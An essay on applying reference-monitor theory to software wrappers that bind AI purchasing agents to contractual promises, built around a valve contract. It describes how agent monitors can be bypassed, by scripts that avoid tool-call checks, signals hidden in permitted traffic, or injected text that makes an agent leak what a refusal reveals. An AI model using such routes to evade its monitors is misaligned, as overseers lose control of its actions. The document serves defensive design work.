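# Reference monitor principles applied to AI commitment wrappers

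## Commitments, wrappers and the reference monitor

A commitment wrapper is a layer of ordinary software or hardware around an AI agent that stops the agent from breaking a promise made to another party. The agent's core is a learned policy, a neural network that chooses actions and whose behaviour nobody can fully predict. The wrapper is conventional engineering, such as a program that checks requests and a bank key that only this program can use. Researchers in computer security have studied such checking layers since 1972, when a study for the US Air Force described the reference monitor and set three requirements for it. The monitor must check every relevant action, resist tampering, and be small enough to verify. The Air Force wanted to protect its machines against their users, but a commitment wrapper must also keep the machine's owner from breaking the promise, which makes each requirement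 harder to meet.

### Credible commitment

A bargainer can gain by giving up options. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, the economist Thomas Schelling quotes his own statement that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is an army that burns the bridge behind it. The army can no longer retreat, and an enemy who knows this has less reason to hold out. Promises work the same way. A supplier will spend money for a customer who cannot walk away, but may refuse if the customer only says he won't.

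*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that going back on it becomes impossible or significantly costly. The commitment is credible when other actors believe that the actor will follow through. A firm can bind itself and gain nothing because outsiders can't tell that it has done so, and a firm that outsiders fully trust may still be free to cheat. A wrapper therefore has to supply both the constraint and the grounds for believing in it.

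Many devices already do this for people. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe et al., 2020) separates "soft" devices, which change incentives, from "hard" ones, which remove options. A contract with a penalty clause is soft, while a wrapper that refuses to send a forbidden order is hard. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) gives the examples of escrow payments, legal contracts and assurance contracts, under which pledges take effect only once enough people have pledged. It suggests that a device for AI agents might be just an interface to one of these, or might need its own design. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) lists smart contracts, programs that carry out an agreement automatically, among the controls for agents that deal across organisations. It also recommends cancellation periods for high-value commitments, so that a party can contest or unwind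 an agreement that somebody has exploited. This is sensible protection for the party making the promise, but if that party can cancel at will, it is not committed until the period ends.

Hammond and colleagues point out that some commitments may be credible only to the extent that a human cannot intervene. Their case study is the Soviet Perimeter system, or "Dead Hand", which was meant to guarantee a nuclear launch if the leadership was incapacitated. Purchasing contracts involve the same trade-off between credibility and human control on a much smaller scale, because every emergency override that a firm keeps for itself is also a way out of its promise. Hammond and colleagues also warn that a device that makes promises credible makes threats credible too, which helps extortionists.

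### The valve contract

One example will serve throughout. Firm A runs a purchasing agent, an AI system that compares quotes, places orders and pays invoices. A's agent makes supplier B the following promise:

1. A will order valves from nobody but B until 31 March.
2. The exclusivity lapses if B quotes above 50 euros a unit.
3. A will pay B 10,000 euros within 24 hours of delivery.

The first clause is a prohibition, the second is an exception to it, and the third is a duty, meaning a commitment to do something by a deadline. B must spend 30,000 euros on tooling before it can deliver anything. If the exclusivity holds, B earns 80,000 euros before tooling costs. If A buys elsewhere, B earns nothing and cannot recover the 30,000.

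Let *p* be the probability, in B's estimation, that A keeps the promise. B's expected profit from investing is then

*p* × 80,000 + (1 − *p*) × 0 − 30,000 = 80,000*p* − 30,000 euros.

This is positive when *p* exceeds 30,000 / 80,000 = 0.375. At *p* = 0.5, B expects to gain 10,000 euros, and at *p* = 0.3 it expects to lose 6,000. The calculation assumes that B cares only about the average outcome and would otherwise earn nothing from the money. For simplicity, it also leaves out the 10,000 euro payment. The threshold is the cost of the investment divided by what it brings in, so tooling that cost 60,000 euros would raise it to 0.75.

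B has reason to doubt A because A's position changes once B has paid for the tooling. B can no longer withdraw its investment, and if a rival then offers valves at 45 euros, A has a reason to switch. B can foresee this. If it puts *p* at 0.3, it declines, and A loses a supplier even if its promise was sincere. Because A also loses when B doesn't believe it, A might pay for a device that restricts its own freedom. B needs only enough evidence to raise its estimate above 0.375, a modest threshold compared with the near-certainty that security engineering tends to aim for.

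### The agent's stack

The simplest device would be an instruction to the agent to keep the promise, but this gives B little to rely on. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (2026) tested language models in a simulated workplace chat where several people could address an agent that had made a promise. Smaller models kept promises even after the person entitled to them had released the agent. Larger models, and those that reason at length before answering, dropped promises on anyone's direct word, and nearly all the models obeyed a bystander who reinstated a promise. The workplace was synthetic and its replies scripted, so the results may not carry over neatly to purchasing. Still, an agent that gives up a promise when the wrong person asks is a poor basis for spending 30,000 euros.

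Wording the instruction more carefully does not fix this. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) argues that a rule in the prompt reaches the model through the same input as the untrusted data it is supposed to control, so the data can override the rule. The paper concludes that a reference monitor has to sit outside the model, but adds that this is not enough, because the check must also cover every path and a second model acting as monitor still receives text that the agent controls. Many agents in production use a second language model to review proposed commands, according to *Tether* (2026). *Tether*'s own monitor, built for agents that work through a computer terminal, instead runs a policy written in Lean 4, a programming language that is also a proof checker.

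"Outside the model" covers a good deal of machinery, which the table sets out for firm A.

| Part | What it does | Example at firm A |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Chooses the next action; this is the learned policy | Picks a supplier |
| Harness | Feeds the model its input and turns its output into calls to tools | The program that runs the agent in a loop |
| Memory | Keeps information from one session to the next | Past quotes, a note of B's exclusivity |
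| Monitor | Decides whether a requested action may run | Compares each order with the three clauses |
| Credentials | Prove to other systems that a request has authority | The bank key, the login for an ordering portal |
| Tools | Give the agent an interface for acting or looking things up | The order form, the payment function |
| Sensors | Bring in facts about the world | The scanner at the loading dock |
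| Actuators | Produce the outward effect | The server that sends an order to a supplier |
| Host | Runs the software above | The operating system and A's cloud account |
| Hardware | Runs the host and keeps time | Processor, storage, clock |
| Outside services | Supply facts or effects from other firms' systems | The bank, the carrier's tracking page |

The commitment wrapper consists of the monitor and whatever the monitor holds. The wrapper has custody of a bank key if it alone has the key, so that no payment can be made without the wrapper. The harness runs the agent, while the monitor can refuse the agent's actions. The harness may contain the monitor or only call it, and everyday usage blurs the distinction between them.

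Several parties usually supply these components. *Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (2025) describes an analyst agent that combines an outside provider's model, the enterprise's own adapter (a small set of extra weights), independent tools and a separate retrieval agent. Anyone relying on the result has to trust every supplier that influences it. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026), which is about tracing agents back to their owners, assumes a common arrangement in which a vendor hosts the model, the owner controls the rest of the infrastructure, and neither the vendor nor an outsider tracing the agent can see into the owner's part. B would be in much the same position as that outsider. Most of the components that could break the promise run on equipment that A controls, and A is the only party with a motive to break it.

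### Anderson's three requirements

The reference monitor was a response to a different problem. The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances, and some with none, to share machines that held classified files, but the computers on the market could not support this securely. Anderson reported on the problem for a panel of specialists in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (1972), and explained in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972) why it was new. Older computers had served one user at a time, so staff could isolate each job and guard it according to its contents. On a shared machine, the programs and data of many users sat in memory together, and only the operating system kept them apart. Many users wrote their own programs, and a hostile user could write one to take over the operating system. Anderson found that nearly all systems of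 the time had no protection against a deliberate attempt to do this.

Anderson's remedy begins with a table. It lists the subjects (users, and programs acting for them) against the objects (files, devices, other programs) and records what each subject may do with each object. The reference monitor is the idea that every attempt by a subject to use an object must pass a check against that table. The hardware and software that carry out the check must meet three requirements:

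1. They must be tamper-proof. If a user can alter the check, its verdicts are worthless.
2. They must run on every attempt. If designers suspend the check for some group of programs, those programs become part of the security apparatus and must themselves be tamper-proof and small.
3. They must be small enough for complete analysis and testing. Otherwise nobody can know that the check works correctly in all cases, and nobody has a basis for certifying the system.

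The second requirement is now called complete mediation, a term from Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder. The third is commonly called verifiability.

Anderson applied the requirements to a commercial machine, the Honeywell 635 with its operating system GCOS III, and the example shows that meeting one requirement can mean failing another. The hardware had a register that confined each user's program to its own area of memory, which is a reference monitor of a sort. But to read or write a file, the program had to call the operating system, most of which ran with the register's check suspended, so the check did not always run. Treating GCOS III itself as the checking mechanism would meet the requirement that the check always run, but the mechanism would then contain between 200,000 and 300,000 instructions, far too many to analyse completely, and testers had already broken into it several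 times. Designers of AI agents face the same difficulty whenever they widen the monitor to cover more of the stack.

The concept also rests on conditions that Anderson listed and set aside. Somebody must reliably identify the users, protect the machine physically and secure the lines to it, and the hardware must work properly. The Air Force could meet most of these conditions itself, with guards and locked rooms.

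### The trusted computing base

A monitor relies on other parts of the system, so engineers needed a term for everything its protection depends on. The Orange Book, an evaluation standard from the US Department of Defense (1985), defined the trusted computing base as "the totality of protection mechanisms within a computer system", including the hardware, firmware and software that together enforce a security policy. The term was deliberately broader than Anderson's because the standard had to cover systems whose checking mechanism was too large or complex to meet his third requirement. For some of these, the trusted base would be the entire system. The standard called for the trusted base to be as simple as its functions allowed, and noted that confidence in it falls as its code grows.

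In *Authentication in Distributed Systems*, Lampson, Abadi and colleagues (1992) defined the trusted base as "a small amount of software and hardware that security depends on", as distinct from a much larger amount that can misbehave without affecting security. They showed that the base can be kept very small. A server deciding whether to grant a request may have to collect evidence from distant machines, but a very simple algorithm can then check that evidence. If digital signatures protect the evidence, the machines that stored and carried it can stay outside the trusted base. The base then consists of the checking algorithm, the encryption mechanism and the keys, along with the hardware and local operating systems, which they assumed to be trustworthy.

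They called a system "fail-secure" if the failure of a component outside the trusted base can make it refuse a request that it should have granted, but can't make it grant one that it should have refused. A wrongful refusal is only a nuisance under A's promise to order from nobody else, but it can breach A's promise to pay within 24 hours.

The second way of drawing the line suits a counterparty, the party who relies on a commitment, because it gives B a test for each component in the table above. A component belongs to the trusted base if A's promise could be broken when that component fails or whoever runs it is dishonest.

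### The owner as a bound party

The Department of Defense's Orange Book states in its glossary that correct enforcement depends both on the mechanisms in the trusted base and on administrators entering the right parameters, such as a user's clearance. This is hardly controversial in a military computer centre, where administrators work for the organisation that owns the secrets and would harm their own employer by entering a false clearance. But at firm A, the parameter is the rule that valve orders go only to B, and the administrator who can edit it works for the firm that would profit from the edit.

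A classic reference monitor protects a machine's owner against its users, whereas a commitment wrapper binds the owner for an outsider's benefit, so the owner is also a possible adversary.

Anderson worried that the makers of an operating system might hide a "trap door" in it, and he wanted cleared staff to write the security functions in a controlled environment. The Air Force, as the system's owner, would clear the staff and control the environment. A can't offer B an equivalent assurance, because B would have to take A's word about A's own people.

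Like Anderson's 1972 reference monitor, most monitors for AI agents protect a system from the programs running on it. The monitor in *Causality Laundering* (2026) stands between the model and its tools, and the paper claims all three of Anderson's properties for it. The paper uses "tamper-proof" to mean that the agent cannot modify the rules, some of which come from the operator. *Sovereign Execution Broker* (2026) describes a cloud system that protects its infrastructure from the agent by rejecting any change not made with the broker's own credentials. *PerMIT* (2026), a design for securing an agent's memory, assumes that the attacker controls tool outputs and pasted text but not the user's typed commands or decisions. *AgentKernel* (2026) asks which components people must trust in order to constrain an agent that may behave adversarially, and it leaves the agent, its model and its application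 code outside the trusted base. That question is too narrow for B because it doesn't cover who administers the trusted components.

Those designs provide the protection a firm needs when its agent might fall for a malicious email. The arrangement can change when another party runs the agent for the same service. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), a family can bind its own assistant to a travel contract without an escrow, but the contract adds one when the family binds a travel agency's agent that it cannot inspect.

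All three of Anderson's requirements still apply under the reversal, but they must hold against more people. The check must cover an employee of A who telephones another valve maker, since an order placed that way breaks the promise just as one from the agent would. The monitor must be tamper-proof against a firm that owns the building, has the administrator's password and could bring 31 March forward by resetting a clock. B must be able to verify the monitor, or have someone B trusts verify it, because verification by A alone is not enough.

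How much this matters depends on whether B mainly distrusts the agent or A. Suppose B thinks there is a 0.9 chance that A wants to keep the promise and, if so, a 0.4 chance that the unguarded agent would carry it out. The product is 0.36, just short of the 0.375 threshold. A conventional monitor under A's control that raises the second figure to 0.95 brings the product to 0.855, and B invests. Now suppose B thinks there is only a 0.3 chance that A wants to keep the promise. Even an agent that obeyed A perfectly would leave the estimate at 0.3, so no monitor that A can switch off will raise it to the threshold.

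## Which commitments a monitor can enforce

Even if nobody at A can switch the monitor off or place an order without going through it, and its code has no bugs, the monitor may be unable to make A keep its commitments. A monitor that can only observe and block actions will stop an order to a rival, but it cannot make A pay B.

### Safety and liveness

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), worked out the limits of monitors that observe a program's steps one at a time and terminate the program when it is about to break a policy. This class includes reference monitors, firewalls and most of the protection in operating systems. Such a monitor has a record of what the program has done so far. It has no information about what the program will do next, or what it would have done in other circumstances. Any policy that it enforces must therefore meet three conditions:

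1. It must be possible to judge each run of the program on its own, without comparing it to other runs.
2. If a partial run breaks the policy, no continuation can mend it. The program might stop at any moment, so the monitor cannot let a bad partial run pass in the hope of a good ending.
3. Every breach must show after a finite number of steps.

Policies that meet these conditions are safety properties, which require that some bad thing never happen. More exactly, *P* is a safety property if every run that violates *P* has a finite prefix such that all runs with that prefix also violate *P*. A's promise to order only from B is a safety property because once A orders from a rival, nothing A does afterwards can undo the violation.

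A liveness property requires that something good eventually happen. Whatever has happened so far in a run, some continuation would still satisfy it. The promise "A will pay B", with no deadline, is a liveness property. After ten years without payment, A could still pay tomorrow, so no finite record can prove a breach, and a monitor that intervenes only on proof of a breach will never intervene.

The first condition rules out other promises that a supplier might want. Suppose A also promised not to use B's confidential quote when bargaining with other valve makers. The record shows what A offered a rival, but not what A would have offered if B's quote had been different, so a monitor can only enforce a stricter substitute, such as a ban on all messages to rivals once the agent has opened the quote. Schneider's first example of an enforceable policy is similar: a program may not send messages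 after it has read a file. The substitute protects B but also blocks some harmless messages that A wanted to send.

### The exclusivity clause as an automaton

Schneider specified enforceable policies as security automata. A security automaton has a set of states, one or more of them initial, a set of inputs, and a transition function that gives the next state or states for each state and input. Each step the program is about to take is an input. If the automaton has a transition for that input, it makes the transition and the step goes ahead. Otherwise, the monitor stops the program.

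A's exclusivity and its exception need two states. The automaton starts in "Exclusive".

| State | Input | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| Exclusive | Valve order to B | Exclusive |
| Exclusive | Valve order to anyone else | No transition: the monitor refuses |
| Exclusive | B quotes 50 euros or less | Exclusive |
| Exclusive | B quotes more than 50 euros | Free |
| Exclusive | 31 March ends | Free |
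| Free | Any of the above | Free |

If B quotes 48 euros and the agent then tries to buy from a rival at 45, the automaton is still in "Exclusive" and the monitor blocks the order. If B had quoted 52 first, the automaton would have moved to "Free" and the monitor would have allowed the same order. The contract leaves open whether the exclusivity returns if B later cuts its quote to 49, but the table has to specify this, and in this table the exclusivity does not return.

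Terminating the whole agent over one bad order would be drastic. Schneider showed that a monitor can instead notify the program of the attempted violation and let it try something else, without changing which policies are enforceable. He also showed that several monitors running in tandem enforce all their policies, so A could run one for the exclusivity commitment and another for a spending cap.

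A monitor that blocks too much never violates a safety property. If it refused every order, it would preserve exclusivity, but A would have no valves. Blocking too much can breach the payment clause, however, because the spending cap could block the payment to B.

Defining the automaton's inputs takes as much care as defining its states. Schneider warned that a program may have many ways to send a message, some well hidden, and that the definition of "send" must include them all. In *Instrumenting Runtime Enforcement*, Hublet, Basin and colleagues make developers responsible for ensuring that a system reports the right events to the monitor for its concrete actions. If the monitor does not count an email to a rival's sales desk as a valve order, the automaton will stay in "Exclusive" while A breaks its promise.

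### Why the payment clause needs more

One way to enforce a duty is to forbid every other action. Schneider considered a seller who has taken a customer's money, and wrote an automaton that permits the seller only to deliver the service, but the seller can still do nothing. Similarly, a monitor could refuse every order by A's agent until A has paid B, but A could leave the agent idle. The restriction gives B leverage if A needs its purchasing agent more than the 10,000 euros, but B may still never be paid. *Event Systems and Access Control* also considers reading an obligation as a ban on all other activity, but rejects this in favour of liveness. It notes that a payment obligation would more naturally have a real-time deadline.

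Adding a 24-hour deadline to the duty to pay after delivery makes it a safety property, because a finite record can show that 24 hours passed without a payment. Yet a monitor that can only halt the agent still cannot enforce the duty, because the deadline passes even if the agent is halted. Schneider demonstrated this with a rule that no user may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. If the rule counts the program's own steps instead of seconds, halting works, because a halted program takes no further steps. A monitor that only watches and halts can enforce only safety properties, and it cannot enforce all of them.

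The deadline is easy to check. *Mission-Aware Attestation Envelopes for Time-Critical Autonomous Action* (2026), a study that connects a driving simulator to security hardware, uses time limits that depend on the data in each request. Its monitor calculates the absolute deadline when the request arrives and stores it with the record, so checking the deadline only requires comparing two times. If A's valves arrive at 14:00 on 3 March, the monitor stores 14:00 on 4 March. The component that records the arrival matters as much as the comparison, because a false arrival time produces a false deadline.

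What the monitor lacks is the power to act. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003), in *Edit Automata*, modelled monitors as machines that edit a program's stream of actions, and distinguished four kinds:

- A truncation automaton can only halt the program, like Schneider's monitors.
- A suppression automaton can also drop single actions.
- An insertion automaton can halt the program or add actions.
- An edit automaton can do all of these.

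Under one definition of enforcement, a monitor must output a stream that obeys the policy and must preserve the meaning of any run that was already compliant. If preserving the meaning allows the monitor to delay actions, edit automata can enforce any property of finite runs. They hold back actions until the sequence so far is legal, then release them. For example, if a customer must pay for apples taken from a market, the automaton holds back the taking until the payment comes, then emits both together.

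This result is less useful to B than it looks, because A's monitor can't always hold back actions the way the market's monitor can hold back the apples. It can't hold back a lorry that has already unloaded, or a request for a quote if the agent needs the answer before choosing its next step. For such interactive programs, Ligatti and colleagues recommend a stricter definition, under which every action in a compliant run must go out before the monitor considers the next one. Under this definition, and for a program that might attempt any sequence of actions, all four automata enforce exactly the safety properties, so the power to suppress and insert actions doesn't let a monitor enforce any additional properties.

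They also found that a monitor can do more if something else already constrains the program. For example, if another tool has inserted commands so that a program always closes its files before it exits, a monitor can let the files stay open for a while. Similarly, if A's harness were certain to follow every delivery with a payment, a monitor could allow the delay between them, but B would have to trust the harness as well as the monitor.

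An edit automaton can also fail to enforce a duty, because it inserts an action only when the program attempts one. If A's agent does nothing after the delivery, the automaton receives no input and inserts no payment.

Proactive enforcers remove this limitation by issuing commands at any time. In *Proactive Real-Time First-Order Enforcement*, Hublet, Lima and colleagues developed an algorithm that enforces policies written in metric first-order temporal logic, a language for rules about data and time limits, such as "every delivery leads to a payment within 24 hours". In *Scaling Up Proactive Enforcement* (2025), the same researchers presented EnfGuard, a faster tool that also supports policies with calculations such as totals. They tested it on six benchmarks with real and synthetic policies and logs, and report that it enforces realistic policies without customization.

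The monitor's command "pay B" has no effect unless the monitor can carry it out. Ligatti and colleagues note that a monitor cannot insert an action if it lacks a secret key or password that the action requires, or if it cannot compute the action in time. To pay B without A's cooperation, the monitor needs a reliable report of the delivery, a clock, the bank key, a working connection to the bank and 10,000 euros. The money is the hardest part for A, because A must either set the sum aside in an account that nobody else can draw on or let the monitor refuse other spending.

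### Blocking an action before it is too late

Suppose A keeps the money in its ordinary account. The account holds 12,000 euros when the valves arrive, and the agent wants to spend 3,000 on packaging. Buying packaging breaks no clause of the contract, but the monitor has to refuse the purchase because the remaining 9,000 euros would not be enough to pay B.

*Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015) presents a way to construct such monitors automatically. It is meant for hardware designs that are too complex to verify, such as a traffic light controller that must never show green in both directions. The monitor, called a shield, reads the design's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when a violation would otherwise become unavoidable. It cannot halt the hardware or delay its output, so it must get each correction right without knowing the next input. The construction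 therefore allows for every possible input. For A, this would include a bank that never completes a transfer, so no shield could guarantee that A keeps a promise to pay.

Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, added a model of the environment. They built shields for reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error, as follows:

1. Write the commitment as an automaton that distinguishes safe from unsafe states.
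2. Write a second automaton that models the environment. It may be coarse, but it must allow everything that the real environment can do.
3. Combine the two into a game. In each round the environment chooses an observation and the agent chooses an action. The agent loses if the commitment breaks while the environment is behaving as the model allows.
4. Find the winning region, the states from which the agent can avoid losing whatever the environment does. Start with all the safe states and strike out any from which the environment can force the game out of the set. Repeat until there is nothing left to strike out.
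5. Permit an action only if it leads to a state in the winning region.

One application is a hot water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 2 litres per second can flow in, and once the inflow is open it must stay open for three seconds. The shield prevents the controller from opening the inflow when the tank holds more than 93 litres, since another 6 litres could arrive before the controller can close it.

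The payment clause can be modelled as a smaller game in which the agent acts every six hours after delivery. Each time, it can pay B, buy the packaging or wait. The model assumes that a bank transfer takes either 6 or 12 hours and that no new money comes in. B must receive its money by hour 24. Working backwards from this deadline gives the following table for the time before A has sent the payment.

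| Hours since delivery | Balance in euros | Can A still be sure of paying on time? | Permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 12,000 | No, the transfer might arrive at hour 30 | None keeps the promise for certain |
| 12 | 12,000 | Yes | Pay |
| 6 | 12,000 | Yes | Pay or wait |
| 0 | 12,000 | Yes | Pay or wait |
| Any | 9,000 | No | None keeps the promise for certain |

The shield never permits the packaging, because that leads to the last row. It permits waiting at hours 0 and 6 but not at hour 12, when waiting leads to the first row. At hour 12 the only permitted action is sending the payment, and if the agent does not send it, the monitor must. The real limit for a promise to pay within 24 hours is therefore 12 hours, which depends entirely on the assumption about the bank.

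If transfers could take 30 hours, even hour 0 would lie outside the winning region. No shield could then guarantee the clause, and A would benefit from knowing this before signing. If the model allows 12 hours but a transfer over a weekend takes 24, the shield will let the agent wait until hour 12, and the money will arrive at hour 36. Alshiekh and colleagues' guarantee holds only in environments that conform to the model. Their game counts any departure from the model as a win for the agent, so the shield does not guard against one.

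The model is therefore part of B's trusted base. A benefits from an optimistic model because it leaves A's money free for longer, but a pessimistic model protects B, so B should be wary of a model that A wrote alone.

A shield can either give the agent a list of safe actions or check the agent's chosen action and replace it if it is unsafe. The replacement may be any safe action, which is a risk for the owner. If the agent tries to order from a rival, the shield could preserve the exclusivity by ordering from B instead, but A may not want more of B's valves. Refusal is the better response to a forbidden order, and replacement suits a duty that only one action can still fulfil. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the agent rank several actions, and the shield takes the highest-ranked safe one.

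The shields must stay in place after training, because punishing the agent for unsafe choices does not guarantee that its final policy avoids them. B should therefore not accept as sufficient an assurance that A's agent was trained behind a shield.

*Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) makes shields easier to build. Its method generates the environment model from the code of a simulated grid world with a single command, and computes the shield once, before training. In one test the agent must reach a goal on slippery ground without falling into lava. In another it must evade an adversary, and the shield assumes the adversary will behave in the worst possible way. The slippery ground makes the risk probabilistic, so the experiments compare shields with different thresholds. A probabilistic guarantee could satisfy B, which only needs to put *p* above 0.375.

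Users of this tool do not have to write or even inspect the model. This is convenient for a researcher who owns the simulation, but it would not suit B, who relies on the model. The automation also requires the environment to be a program. Nobody has source code for A's market, so someone has to describe by hand how banks and carriers behave.

### Inputs and powers

Whether a monitor can enforce a clause depends on what it can do about each event. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (2024) labels events as observable, suppressable or causable, and notes that the labels depend on how engineers build the system. Use of personal data becomes suppressable if the system always requests the monitor's permission first. At A, an order to a rival is suppressable if the ordering system always requests permission first, a payment is causable if the monitor has the bank key, and a lorry's arrival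 is at best observable.

The table sorts commitments by what the monitor needs to enforce them. Many contracts combine several types, as A's does. The requirements in each row include those for checking an action. If a condition takes judgement, such as whether a valve is defective, the monitor may also need a learned detector.

| Type of commitment | Example at firm A | Inputs | Powers |
|---|---|---|---|
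| Single action | No valve orders to anyone but B | The requested order and its recipient | Suppress the order |
| History | No messages to rivals after the agent has opened B's quote | The requested message, and a stored record of earlier actions | Suppress the message |
| World condition | The exclusivity lapses if B quotes above 50 euros | The requested order, and a true report of B's quote | Suppress the order while the condition requires it |
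| Duty with a deadline | Pay B 10,000 euros within 24 hours of delivery | A true report of the delivery, a clock, the account balance, and a model of how long the bank takes | Cause the payment, which takes the money, the bank key and a connection; suppress spending that would make it impossible |

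## Complete mediation: closing every route to the protected resource

A monitor can suppress an order only if the order reaches it. A's agent might order valves through a script that bypasses the monitor, or a buyer at A might order them by telephone. Complete mediation requires that no action on a protected resource take effect without passing through the monitor. This is harder to achieve for a promise that binds a whole firm than for one that binds only the firm's agent.

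### Confinement and custody

In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that "every access to every object must be checked for authority." They added that the check must cover start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance, and that the system needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. They were sceptical of reusing the result of an earlier check to save time, because the authority may have changed since. At firm A, a maintenance login that lets technicians send orders while the monitor restarts would break the rule. So would an order form that stays unlocked for the rest of the day after one approved order to B.

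Saltzer and Schroeder also asked how to find out whether a user, O'Hara, can access file X. Looking up O'Hara's rights is not enough, because he may be able to change the list of people with access to X, or change who controls that list, and so on. B likewise has to ask whether there is any way A could buy valves elsewhere before 31 March. Checking the agent's permissions covers only a small part of that question, because A's purchasing manager can place orders directly, A's administrator can open a second account on the ordering portal, and A's directors can open an account at another bank.

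The two ways to achieve complete mediation are confinement and custody. Under confinement, the agent's only route to the outside world runs through the monitor. (Saltzer and Schroeder used "confinement" more narrowly, to mean letting a borrowed program use data without letting it release the data.) Under custody, only the wrapper holds the key, login or money that the action needs, so no one, including the owner, can take the action by bypassing the wrapper.

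Saltzer and Schroeder's protected subsystem is a forerunner of custody. It is a set of programs and data in which only those programs can access the data directly. Everyone else has to call the programs at fixed entry points. Whoever writes the subsystem can therefore impose any rule a program can express. Their examples include a file that users can open only on weekdays between nine and four, and one that can be changed only if two users agree.

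Confinement alone is not enough for the valve contract. Suppose A runs its agent on a perfectly sealed machine and the monitor refuses every order to a rival. A's buyer can still see the rival's price of 45 euros and order by telephone, or through the portal with the second account. B then loses its 30,000 euros even though the monitor worked as designed.

The benefit of custody depends on how many routes it closes. Suppose A keeps its promise whenever it doesn't want to switch suppliers. B thinks there is a 0.7 chance that A will want to switch, and a 0.9 chance that A's staff would then find a way around a confined agent. B's estimate that A keeps the promise is 1 − 0.7 × 0.9 = 0.37, just below the threshold of 0.375. If the wrapper also holds the portal login, the purchasing card and the bank key, B might lower the chance of a workaround from 0.9 to 0.4. The estimate would then rise to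 0.72, and investing would bring B an expected profit of 27,600 euros.

Custody works only where the wrapper has something to hold. It suits the payment clause well because the wrapper can hold the 10,000 euros. It suits exclusivity less well because A could order valves by telephone without the login and pay for them later from an account that the wrapper has no record of. Holding the login and the card still makes the promise harder to break, which may be enough for B.

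The wrapper must also be the only holder of the bank key. Saltzer and Schroeder compared protected information to diamonds in one vault, where anyone with a copy of the combination can take any of them. If somebody at A noted down the key before handing it over, they can still use it without going through the wrapper, and B can't tell by looking at the key. It is safer for the wrapper to generate a new key and for the bank to cancel the old one.

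Another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, separation of privilege, divides control between two keys, as banks do with safe-deposit boxes. If B held one of two keys to the account from which A buys valves, A could not pay a rival from it without B. This arrangement suits a prohibition, but it would work badly for a duty such as the payment clause, because A could block the payment by withholding its own key. A duty therefore needs a wrapper that can act alone.

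### Four places for a monitor

A monitor's position determines which actions it can check and how much it can determine about their purpose. *AgentKernel* explains that a check on a tool's parameters can miss a child process that the tool starts. A check on system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system, covers that process but does not reveal its purpose.

Designers have tried at least four positions for the monitor. ARM (Agentic Reference Monitor), from *Causality Laundering*, checks tool calls. *Tether* works at the level of system calls. *KAIROS* (Hempel, Loose and colleagues, 2026) puts a monitor at the edge of a virtual machine that contains the agent. *Sovereign Execution Broker* controls the credentials that the target system accepts. The table shows how one forbidden order, for 100 valves from a rival at 45 euros each, is handled at each position.

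| Position | What the monitor receives | What can escape it |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls (*Causality Laundering*) | The name of the ordering tool, the supplier, the item, the quantity and the price | An order sent by a script that the agent wrote |
| System calls (*Tether*) | A process read certain files and contacted a network address | An order through a background process or database, unless the policy blocks these outright |
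| Edge of the virtual machine (Hempel and colleagues) | A request to the rival's web address, with its decrypted content | A signal hidden in permitted traffic, or advice in the agent's reply to a buyer |
| Credentials at the resource (*Sovereign Execution Broker*) | A request to use a login or key for a stated operation | An order that needs none of the credentials in custody |

### Tool calls and what refusals reveal

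ARM sits between the model and the tools, so it receives an order in nearly the same form as the contract describes it, and a rule that the supplier must be B can be written in one line. ARM also keeps a graph of where each argument came from, including individual fields, so it can treat the name in a contact record as trusted and the email address in the same record as untrusted.

The tradeoff is narrow coverage. *Causality Laundering* claims complete mediation by assuming that ARM is the only path from the agent to its tools. If one of those tools runs code, ARM receives the script's text but does not track what the script does. A's agent could write a script that assembles the rival's web address from fragments and posts the order there.

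The paper is mainly about a leak that the monitor itself causes. Suppose an attacker's text persuades an agent to read a protected password file. The monitor refuses, but the wording of the refusal reveals that the file exists, and the agent emails this fact to the attacker. An ordinary record of data flows doesn't show the leak, because no data came out of the file. An attacker can also probe many files to map what the system protects.

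The exclusivity clause leaks information in the same way. The monitor refuses an order to a rival only while the exclusivity is in force, so a refusal reveals that B has not quoted above 50 euros. A rival can therefore learn about B's confidential price by persuading A's agent to attempt an order and finding out the result.

ARM records each refusal in the graph and links it to the agent's next tool call, assuming the refusal may have influenced that call. It blocks any tool call that can be traced back to a refusal. In a test of three constructed attacks, including the password example, ARM stopped all three, while a simpler version without the graph stopped none. Each attack was built to exercise one feature of the graph, so the test shows that those features work but doesn't measure how often ARM would stop attacks in use.

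The paper acknowledges that the defence is also crude, because it can block harmless calls that follow a refusal. This matters more to B than to the operator of an email assistant. If A's agent tries a rival, is refused and then tries to pay B's invoice, the rule could block the payment. A wrapper that has to perform duties should make its own payments, where such a rule doesn't apply.

### System calls

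*Tether* runs a command in a disposable copy of the file system instead of predicting its effects from its text. It records the system calls and holds network requests at a proxy. From this record it infers a short list of general actions, such as copying a file or uploading it to a network address. If the policy allows them all, *Tether* makes the changes permanent and releases the requests. Otherwise, it discards both.

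This closes the gap that scripts open at the tool layer. It also lets the monitor allow a command once and block the same command later. In the paper's example, an agent uploads a harmless report, copies a confidential inventory into the report file, and then runs the same upload command again. *Tether* allows the first upload and blocks the second because the copied data kept its "sensitive" label.

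However, system calls show only that a process read one file and wrote another, not whether the second file contains anything from the first. *Tether* assumes that it does. A search command such as grep opens every file it searches, so it counts as having read any secrets in them. Suppose A has promised to send no messages to rivals once its agent has opened B's quote. A routine search through the folder of quotes would then bar the agent from messaging any rival, even if the search found nothing.

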